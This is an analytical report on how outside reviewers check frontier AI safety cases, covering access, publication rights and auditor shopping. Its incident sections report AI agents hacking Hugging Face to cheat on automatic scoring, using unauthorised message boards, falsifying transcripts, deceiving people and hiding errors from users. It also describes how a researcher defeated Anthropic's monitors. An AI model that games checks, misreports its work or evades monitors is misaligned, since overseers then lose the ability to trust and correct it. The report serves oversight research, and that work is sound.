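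Barrett and colleagues then challenged the claim that severe harm requires great stealth. DeepMind had argued that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need comparable skill. They gave two counter-examples in which one change to an important system caused severe harm without anyone having to hide anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

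The CrowdStrike example is stronger, because Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. Both were accidents that people noticed quickly, and a model trying to do lasting damage might have to stay hidden for longer. But DeepMind's argument depends on the general premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and a single counter-example refutes that. DeepMind could still reply that a computer outage does not significantly harm humanity, and readers cannot settle this because severe harm is not defined.

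The reviewers considered the tests moderately good evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities on those tasks, but only weak evidence that it would lack them in real use, partly because DeepMind had not shown that the model had performed as well as it could. They also argued that test results cannot justify a high-stakes deployment without evidence about the company's working methods and human oversight, which the case barely described.

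Overall, the reviewers found gaps in DeepMind's safety case that would be important if it were meant to support a deployment decision. They could not establish whether DeepMind had used it that way or had published it only as exploratory research. If it was only exploratory, they held it to a stricter standard than it was written to meet. They also praised the case for being unusually explicit about its structure and some of its weaknesses. They do not report any changes by DeepMind in response.

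Limited contact with DeepMind slowed the review. Barrett and colleagues spent time reconstructing the system, the hazards and the level of risk because DeepMind had not published its own analyses of them. With closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents before going further.

### METR's own assessment of four companies

The developer chose the question in those four reviews, but METR set its own question for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

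METR assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any person's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and private information about how it used and monitored them. The assessment covers 16 February to 16 March 2026.

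METR looked for means, motive and opportunity. Its *Progress Report* (2026) lists the evidence, which included six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges. On means, METR found that agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check, but were much weaker at strategy and stealth. On motive, it found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to finish it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

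To examine opportunity, a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for some weeks and tested its monitoring by acting as a misbehaving model. The researcher defeated the existing monitors with modest effort, but they would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. Current models have to reason in writing when a problem is hard, so METR concluded that they would find it very difficult to defeat the monitors in the same way.

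METR judged overall that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust against the companies' efforts to stop them. It expected this to change substantially within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. It did not report any changes the companies made as a result.

The judgement relies partly on what the companies told METR about how their models work, and on their statement that they had not intentionally trained the written reasoning to look legible. The value of monitoring depends on whether those statements are true. Anthropic's first checklist answer in 2025 concerned a closely related point and turned out to be doubtful, though Anthropic apparently did not mean to mislead.

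METR also allowed any company to leave silently before approving the use of its private information, so readers cannot know whether another company withdrew. It tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and it left out some unflattering claims that it could neither solidly defend nor tie closely to its main assessment. The findings therefore describe the group better than any one member, and a regulator could not use them to decide which of the four companies needs a deeper check.

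### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, went to OpenAI to find out how the agents had behaved. OpenAI had planned for them to spend two days on site but invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

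METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) answers seven agreed questions about what the agents did and why, but does not assess a safety case. The three investigators received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and they spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not run the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves.

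They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of the agents joined the attack, mainly, it seems, to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so that they could cheat.

The repeat visits made a large difference. For the first two, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out that this set was incomplete, and OpenAI then provided a much fuller one. To check the new set, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to a transcript. They estimated that the set included the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. They learned only on the third visit that a term they had taken for a phase of one of the agents' projects was an agent's name.

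Nobody could have read all the transcripts in six days, since many ran to millions of words or word fragments. The investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. About 5% of the agents in the attack had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

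The records were not fully reliable either, because agents had deliberately falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. Every example the investigators found was easy to spot, but they could not rule out tampering that left no trace.

Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, called the work "not exactly a complete study" when it criticised the terms of OpenAI's new outside assessments in November. That description is fair, and the investigators were open about the limits. The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the account of their motives, which depends more on the AI agents' reading of long and confusing transcripts.

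The agreed scope was also narrow, leaving out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had got into its systems, and whether its planned fixes would be effective. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary for Redwood's readers, Greenblatt (2026) notes that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that this was also out of scope. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation, including of whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, could take weeks or months.

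### What each kind of access revealed

The times in the table are not directly comparable. Barrett and colleagues give the effort their team put in, while METR mostly gives dates.

| Review | Private material | Time | Checked directly | Taken on trust | Conclusion | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot report | Unredacted report, internal review, test samples, checklist answers | Almost ten weeks | Checklist answers, with one employee | Computation estimates and most answers | Risk very low; some doubts about two of the three general claims | Anthropic corrected its account of training pressure |
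| Opus 4.6 report | Unredacted report, internal review, answers to over two dozen questions | Two weeks to a first draft | Cheating, in METR's own tests | Human check of unscanned training tasks | Risk very low; uncertain whether the model could hide bad goals | Anthropic revised its argument; significant issues fell from eight to six |
| Automated research section | Questionnaire, internal review, summaries of follow-ups | About seven weeks | Survey design; the model's abilities | What employees said in follow-ups | Risk very low, but Anthropic's evidence inadequate | METR expected a correction to the survey result |
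| DeepMind's scheming case | None, apart from a brief clarification | About four person-months | Logic, cited sources, past accidents | Test scores | Important gaps | None |
| Frontier Risk Report | Internal models and details of their use at four companies | One-month assessment window | Abilities; monitoring at Anthropic | Statements about training and design | Small rogue deployments plausible, highly robust ones not | None |
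| Hugging Face investigation | Transcripts, messages, talks with nine researchers | Six days on site | Completeness of the records | Some of OpenAI's statements; much of the AI analysis | About 700 agents joined the attack | OpenAI supplied fuller records |

Barrett and colleagues read only public documents and found undefined terms, missing steps in an argument, and evidence too weak for its conclusion in DeepMind's safety case. The gap in Anthropic's argument about automated research was also visible in the public report, and Anthropic had published the five employees' original answers in a separate document about the model. thezvi similarly complains that Anthropic concedes versions of his objections at several points in its August 2026 report without changing its conclusions. Faults like these take relatively little effort to find, so a reviewer should look for them before asking for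 deeper access.

METR needed private information to discover the training pressure on the model's reasoning, the missing survey answer, the 4% of training tasks that the scan had not covered, and the flaws in the side-task test. It depended on Anthropic to disclose each problem or look for it, which worked because the company cooperated.

Direct testing revealed things that documents probably would not have. METR measured the cheating directly, and its researcher had to work inside Anthropic to find out how easily someone could defeat the monitors. METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports had some features of AAL-2 on Brundage and colleagues' scale, such as access to internal records and a staff interview, but they relied too heavily on the company's answers to reach that level.

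None of these reviews could reliably have caught a false answer that the company's staff all believed or repeated, a model the developer never mentioned, or an ability a model hid in every test. METR would probably also have missed a false figure for the computation behind Opus 4.

The reviews also don't show how many ordinary faults the reviewers missed, since none reports planting errors to measure a detection rate. METR and Anthropic's internal team both reviewed the pilot report, but METR saw the internal draft early on, so any overlap between their findings is weak evidence of how much both missed. Barrett's team is better placed to estimate this because its six members each read DeepMind's case and noted their concerns before discussing them. Comparing those lists could give a rough idea of how many faults they all missed.

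## What must a reviewer be able to see and publish?

A reviewer can verify a claim only as far as the developer lets them inspect the evidence for it. More time or skill can't replace missing evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a claim has a 10% chance of being false, and that half of the faults that could make it false show up only in the training records. A reviewer who catches 80% of visible faults but never receives those records catches 40% of all faults. By the formula for a clean review, a clean result then leaves about a 6% chance that the claim is false. Receiving the records would lower that chance to 2.2%, while catching every visible fault without them would still leave it above 5%.

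What a reviewer publishes determines how far others can share the reviewer's confidence. A regulator who sees the verdict but not the evidence has to trust the reviewer, and has little reason to if the developer could change the verdict's wording.

### Matching access to claims

The table applies each kind of access to the invented biological safety case.

| Access | What a reviewer can test with it | What stays open |
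|---|---|---|
| The model, through an ordinary account | Whether a user can easily get dangerous answers today | Whether refusals hide an ability |
| The model without refusals or filters, with its written reasoning | Whether the company's tests brought out the best the model can do | Abilities that neither side's prompts bring out |
| The model's internal numbers | Whether the model holds knowledge that its answers do not show | Much of what the numbers mean, since methods for reading them are immature |
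| Training records and earlier versions of the model | Whether training improved its biology or rewarded it for hiding mistakes | Training runs the company did not disclose |
| Documents | How the company ran the trial with volunteers and scored refusals | Whether staff follow the written procedures |
| Staff | What happens in practice, and what the reviewer forgot to ask | What people do not know or will not say |
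| Internal messages | What employees thought of the tests at the time | What they discussed only in person |

OpenAI has given testers some of the deeper kinds of access for years. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), specialists in biology and hacking tested GPT-5 both with and without its safeguards. Several organisations could also read the model's reasoning directly, to look for deliberate underperformance they might otherwise miss.

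Training records can reveal behaviour that is hard to provoke in a finished model. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that while OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, the model began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors from users. Someone who tested only the released model could easily have missed this.

Documents can partly replace a test that outsiders cannot run. OpenAI retrained gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make it. Few outsiders have the equipment for such an experiment, so OpenAI showed assessors its method and results, and adopted some of their recommendations. The assessors could judge the experiment's design, but they had to trust that OpenAI's records were complete.

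Employees can point a reviewer to problems that aren't in any document. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that they "help you find your blind spots". Internal messages are also useful because employees usually write them without a reviewer in mind. When METR examined Anthropic's staff survey, it had only summaries of the follow-up conversations with five employees. Messages from that time might have shown whether any of the five felt pushed to change their answers.

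A short deadline also limits the depth of a review. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test Astra before its release but received four. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment. AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions that several evaluation organisations have adopted voluntarily, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

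### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company, and Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Altman spoke of "employee-like access" to internal systems. Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence", according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

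This would be a large change from the contract terms that OpenAI published in November 2025, which required an assessor to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. Whatever the assessor discovered by using an unreleased model counted as OpenAI's confidential information, and so did the terms of the contract. An assessor who found a danger in a model that OpenAI used only internally could therefore be barred from publishing it, or even from telling readers what the contract prohibited. OpenAI said it reviewed reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and named several that assessors had published after such a review.

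The companies did not immediately offer what they had pledged. According to a Reuters report in the Indian Express, two people familiar with the negotiations said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

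### METR at Anthropic, Apollo Research at OpenAI

Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR had started work with "employee-like access". NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describe METR's terms. OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research's terms are the best known of the four, and thezvi quotes Apollo's own account of what it may publish.

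| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Four claims about subversion, for agreed models and periods |
| Duration | No end date reported | Four months |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors | Relevant code, data, training results, monitoring systems and earlier versions of models |
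| What the company may withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Information it cannot feasibly provide, or that would endanger security or intellectual property |
| Staff contact | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Employees selected by OpenAI; Apollo can suggest others |
| Redactions | Only in narrow categories fixed in advance; METR can dispute them publicly | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo can explain the effect |
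| Conclusions | METR's own, with no veto for Anthropic | Apollo's own, with a special rule for what employees say |
| Payment | METR takes no payment from AI companies | OpenAI's 2025 policy is to offer all assessors payment that does not depend on results |

METR can follow a lead from one part of Anthropic to another, while Apollo has to stay within what it agreed with OpenAI. For example, if Apollo found signs of a problem in a model outside its list, it would have to ask for more access before investigating. Apollo's narrow scope does help readers, who know which four claims to expect an answer on and will notice if one is missing. A report with a scope as broad as METR's is more useful if it lists the important claims that METR did not get to.

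Anthropic's other evaluators have much weaker rights. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and METR is the only evaluator in the top one. Evaluators in the bottom tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly dispute.

SecureBio, which is in the bottom tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom afterwards. A report on that subject may well contain dangerous details, but a right to redact them would be enough. A right to approve the whole report also lets the company block a harmless statement that its evidence is weak.

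Accenture, a consulting company, works through its AI business, Faculty. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists Accenture's tasks as testing models and their safeguards and assessing whether models behave as intended. Anthropic pays for this work directly but thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also mentions early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

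OpenAI's agreements differ from one assessor to the next:

- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can sample versions of the model from that run, along with training, testing and monitoring records, and sets its own priorities within those limits. The two have also preliminarily agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitors.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI must approve the models, documents and researchers it has access to.
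- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns.

Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it is closer to what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation than to independent verification. thezvi thinks it looks much like contract work.

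### What employees say, and what Apollo may publish

Apollo may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose a researcher tells Apollo that a team switched off a monitor for two weeks during a training run. Apollo can look for the gap in the monitoring records and report it if it finds one. If Apollo doesn't have the records, it has to ask OpenAI for a formal statement. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can publish the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

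The rule has some merit. Employees can be mistaken, or pass on a rumour about a team they don't belong to. A formal statement also commits the company, which can't later dismiss it as one person's impression.

But asking for the statement shows OpenAI what someone said. If only a few approved employees work on the subject, managers may be able to guess who said it, and employees who expect this will say less. A refusal is also informative only if Apollo can describe what OpenAI refused to confirm, for example, that its monitors had run throughout training. Readers would learn almost nothing from hearing only that OpenAI had declined one request.

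Under another rule, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance, according to Boise State Public Radio. An unapproved employee who thinks a manager is hiding a problem therefore can't raise it with Apollo in confidence. For its review of Anthropic's pilot report in 2025, METR could at least contact employees privately.

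### Has OpenAI kept Altman's promise?

Many AI safety researchers think OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Von Arx points out that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones objects that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams. thezvi welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily and the partners are credible, but concludes that they fall short of the promise. OpenAI announced the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September, and did not mention Altman's promise.

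OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not yet on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The first part of the reply is accurate, and Anthropic wrote much the same in September. But it doesn't answer the criticism, because the researchers were comparing the programme with Altman's own words. Anthropic had also given METR much broader access a month earlier, without any agreed standard. OpenAI's better defence is that it calls this a first phase. Its next agreements will show whether access is growing, and one test is whether they include private conversations with employees who are not on the list.

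### What evaluators ask for

Evaluators had already written down what they wanted. Six days after the two pledges, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter sets five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent, keep full editorial control and have no other significant business with the company.
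2. Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and they can report where they disagree.
3. Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak to the board without a filter, and the company's redactions are limited to critical interests such as security and privacy.
4. Evaluators have protection against retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding.
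5. Evaluators have the same access as the company's highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

Neither company's programme meets all of these conditions. Both involve several organisations, so they partly meet the second. Accenture does not meet the first, because it already has a joint business group with Anthropic. SecureBio lacks full editorial control. OpenAI's list of approved employees conflicts with the fifth condition, which includes candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff.

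METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest, but METR cannot freely see the models' architecture (how their parts fit together). According to Clubic, Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies. The letter's exception for third-party data would not cover this restriction, though Anthropic's own risk assessors may not see the architecture either.

A safety case can depend heavily on a model's architecture. METR's report on four companies relied partly on the argument that models have to reason in writing about hard problems. A new architecture could let a model do more of that reasoning where monitors can't see it, so METR would need to know about the change before relying on the same argument again. Anthropic says it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Sharing them should count as justified whenever the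 safety case depends on a claim about the architecture.

METR made its own proposals on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement. It wants private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. For alignment assessments, it proposes a way to find the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's AI agents. For experiments on unreleased models, METR would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including the training code, as an employee studying similar questions. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR would investigate an incident by examining transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour.

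According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment at the company would be "less expansive" than this proposal. METR can therefore look closely at one training run, but a good result would not show that OpenAI's other models are safe.

The evaluators' lists are also requests from one side of a negotiation. According to the Indian Express, OpenAI said in September that companies and evaluators should agree on scope and access before testing. Evaluators would disclose their methods and conflicts of interest and control their findings, while companies could protect sensitive information. Both sides therefore say that evaluators should control their findings. They disagree mostly about how much an evaluator may see and who decides what is sensitive.

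### The case for secrecy

Companies have good reasons to keep some evidence from the public. A full account of the biological example would show an attacker which steps are hardest and where the model helps most. A report on how METR's researcher defeated Anthropic's monitors could help other people, or a model later trained on the text, do the same. These reasons justify withholding details, but rarely a verdict such as "the monitors are easy to defeat".

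Trade secrets are harder to separate from safety evidence. Competitors would benefit from knowing how much computation went into a model, but that information was also material to METR's first review of an Anthropic report.

A report that METR published on 5 November raises the same problem. Working separately from the embedded programme, METR used internal data and interviews with researchers and found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would reveal commercially sensitive information and could show others how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR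 was worried about.

McCandlish's argument is plausible. But readers need to know the causes to judge whether the speedup will continue, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in hiding them whether or not secrecy makes anyone safer. So an outsider has to see what the company removes and say whether the stated reason is genuine.

### Protecting secrets without losing the review

**Clean rooms** let reviewers read sensitive material without taking it away. Reviewers work on the company's premises and machines, and leave with only the notes the company has cleared. This would suit details of model architecture. Reviewers still need to be able to search the material. OpenAI at first gave the Hugging Face investigators an incomplete set of transcripts, and the investigators could not search OpenAI's systems to fill the gaps. The company and the reviewers should also agree in advance on the grounds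 for holding back a note. Otherwise, the company could use clearance to remove criticism.

**Restricted teams** limit how far a secret spreads. METR's six people at Anthropic work under binding agreements, and even METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. But this leaves fewer colleagues who can catch the team's mistakes.

Companies and evaluators have also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. A ban on individuals would be manageable, since METR could assign different people to Anthropic and OpenAI. A ban on whole organisations would force METR to choose between them. The other company may then be unable to find an equally good evaluator. Andrew Freedman, head of the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide.

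Another measure under discussion is to have company employees observe the evaluators as they work. This would probably do the most damage to the review, because staff would be less candid in front of an observer and the company would learn which weaknesses the evaluators were investigating before the review was finished.

**Reports that describe their own gaps** keep sensitive evidence confidential while letting readers judge how much the omissions matter. A report should distinguish evidence that the reviewer saw but could not publish from evidence that the reviewer never saw. Someone outside the company has at least checked the first kind, while claims that rest on the second still depend on the developer's word. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* does part of this by trying to indicate where non-public evidence informed its conclusions.

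For each important gap, the report could give the claim affected, the reason for secrecy, and what would change the conclusion. In the biological example, it might say that the company kept the list of hard steps secret to prevent misuse, and that the reviewers read the list and found one step missing. This would let a regulator know that the first sub-claim had failed without revealing much to an attacker.

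Such notes still leave the public relying on the reviewer's judgement. At AAL-3 on Brundage and colleagues' scale, an oversight body receives the unredacted reports, so it can check that judgement. Under a similar arrangement for METR's November report, a second group bound by the same confidentiality could have checked METR's reasoning without publishing the cause of the speedup.

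## Who should choose and pay the reviewer?

A reviewer with good access and full publishing rights may still go easy on a developer that pays for the review and decides whom to hire next time. Auditor shopping means choosing the reviewer expected to be most lenient, or threatening to switch to one. It weakens a rule on how deep checks must go, even if everyone follows the rule.

### How auditor shopping works

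Suppose a law requires an eight-week review of every load-bearing claim, and three accredited organisations offer one. In this invented example, the first catches 80% of false claims, the second 60% and the third 40%. Developers don't know these figures, but they can read past reports and notice which organisations ask awkward questions when discussing the scope. A developer with a weak safety case hires the third. By the formula for a clean review, if a claim starts with a 10% chance of being false, a clean review by the first organisation lowers that chance to 2.2%, but one by the third lowers it only to 6.3%. Both reviews meet the legal requirement. The stricter organisations then lose clients, which gives them a reason to become less strict.

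Shopping for a favourable review can work even if all reviewers are equally good. A developer could commission three confidential reviews from organisations that each catch 80% of false claims, and publish only the most favourable. If their misses are unrelated, at least one will miss a given false claim 49% of the time, compared with 20% for a single review. If a public register listed each review before it started, readers could see that two reports were missing.

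A developer can also benefit without switching reviewers. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California state assembly member, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators admit to watching what they say because they hope to be invited back. This applies even to METR, which takes no money from AI companies but needs access to their models. Brundage and colleagues warn that assessors may avoid findings that could lose them access to future models. Changing who pays therefore solves only part of the problem, because reviewers would still depend on developers for access.

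### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to counter auditor shopping comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and describe it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required certain highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. Auditors were supposed to visit in three seasons, measure the plant's air and water pollution, and report to the regulator. But plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than the price of taking the measurements. Many auditors apparently skipped some of them.

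The sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to have an audit, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly selected about half (233) for a new system, and the other 240 continued to hire their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A common pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average.
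- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, so both groups had a second measurement to compare with the auditors' reports. The last row of the table is a rough calculation from the researchers' figures. It assumes that the second measurement was correct and that auditors' errors all favoured the plant.

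| | Plants that chose their auditor | Plants under the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the legal limit, by the second measurement | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 28.8% | 5.4% |
| Share of over-limit readings that auditors reported | 35% | 86% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems in the same year reported more pollution at plants under the new system than at their ordinary clients. The firms' terms of work, rather than their skill or honesty, seem to explain the difference.

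If an AI reviewer's detection rate changed as much, a 10% doubt about a claim would drop to 6.7% after a reviewer chosen by the developer found no problems, but to 1.5% if the reviewer worked under the new system. Nobody knows whether the effect would be that large for AI, but few changes to the length of a review could have as large an effect.

Plants under the new system also polluted less than those under the old, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The difference was mostly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, which shrank to 0.11 when Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings.

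The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit. An accurate review of an AI developer would probably also change little if nobody acts on a bad result.

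The experiment could not separate the effects of the four parts. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped on its own. Duflo and colleagues think the parts also depend on one another. A plant could bribe its assigned auditor if nobody repeated the measurements, and an auditor could still win clients by being known as lenient if assignment were not random.

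The reform would be harder to copy for AI reviews. Engineers can remeasure pollution with the same instruments, but no instrument shows whether a model is hiding an ability. Gujarat also had at least 34 audit firms to draw from in each year of the experiment. Many of its auditors had barely done the work, so there was more room for improvement than there may be among today's AI evaluators.

### Credit ratings and breast implants

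Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into securities and paid credit rating agencies to grade them. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl writes that if someone at an agency thought a bundle didn't deserve the top grade, the bank would go to a more compliant competitor. The agencies had government approval, but they lost business immediately if they refused to give high ratings, while any penalty for an inaccurate rating would come years later.

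Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that support this account. At one rating agency, an internal monitoring team judged complex securities more accurately than the team that dealt with clients. Another study compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same company differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

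AI reviewers, like rating agencies, would depend on the party under review for future work. But the agencies rated thousands of securities, and researchers could later check which ones had failed. AI developers release a few major models a year, and if none causes a catastrophe, that is weak evidence that the reviews were good. Scholl adds that the customers of AI companies may not demand strict reviews, because they would not bear all of the harm themselves.

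The case of the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) is more about deception. PIP sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical silicone, and around 300,000 women worldwide received its implants. European rules let PIP choose and pay a notified body, a private organisation that a government has approved to check products. It chose the German company TÜV Rheinland, whose inspectors made eight announced visits between 1998 and 2008. They never tested the implants or looked at the business records, and PIP's founder later admitted that staff had hidden the evidence before visits. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. In 2017, the EU's highest court ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits or test devices, but had to act if there were signs of a problem.

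PIP deceived the reviewer it had hired, so its case is not clear evidence of auditor shopping. Another honest reviewer who followed the same routine would probably have missed the fraud too. A simple laboratory test could have identified the silicone, but AI reviewers have no such test for most claims. The nearest AI equivalent of PIP's deception is a developer showing reviewers a safer version of its model than the one customers use. An AAL-2 auditor is supposed to check for this.

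### Six ways to arrange the choice

The main proposals for AI differ in who selects the reviewer, who funds the review, and what the reviewer could lose by being lenient.

| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who pays | What a lenient reviewer risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's choice, with disclosure | Developer | Developer | Its reputation |
| Random assignment | An outside body, by lot | A common pool | Bonuses and future work |
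| Competing IVOs | Developer, from a licensed list | Usually the developer | Its licence |
| Supervisor of auditors | Developer | Developer | Fines or loss of accreditation |
| Mandatory insurance | Insurer | Insurer, from the developer's premiums | Its contract, if the insurer has to pay a claim |
| Government institute | Government | Taxpayers | Criticism from parliament and the public |

### Disclosure and cooling-off periods

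The least disruptive option lets developers choose their reviewer but restricts conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to hold no shares directly in a company they audit, and everyone else on the team to disclose any shares they hold. Contracts would have standard terms, and payment would not depend on the result. Staff would have to wait before moving between a developer and its auditor.

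Some of these rules don't fit such a small field. Other professions treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as a threat to the firm's independence. An auditor whose only clients were five equally large frontier developers would earn 20% of its fees from each, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit. A long waiting period would also exclude many of the few people with the right skills. Brundage and colleagues propose that people who recently worked for a developer could still do narrow technical tasks for a lead auditor.

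The Gujarat experiment gives reason to doubt that such rules are enough. The old system required auditors to renew their certification every two years, barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years running, and could revoke their certification for filing false reports. Auditors still falsely reported more than a quarter of readings as compliant.

Supporters could reply that few people read the Gujarat reports, while specialists examine every major AI review. Duflo and colleagues agree that reputation can matter more in a market with few auditors. But they point out that in the United States, even very concentrated markets have not kept reports reliable without oversight. Disclosure costs little, so it is worth requiring immediately, but it mainly helps readers decide how far to trust a report.

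### Drawing the reviewer by lot

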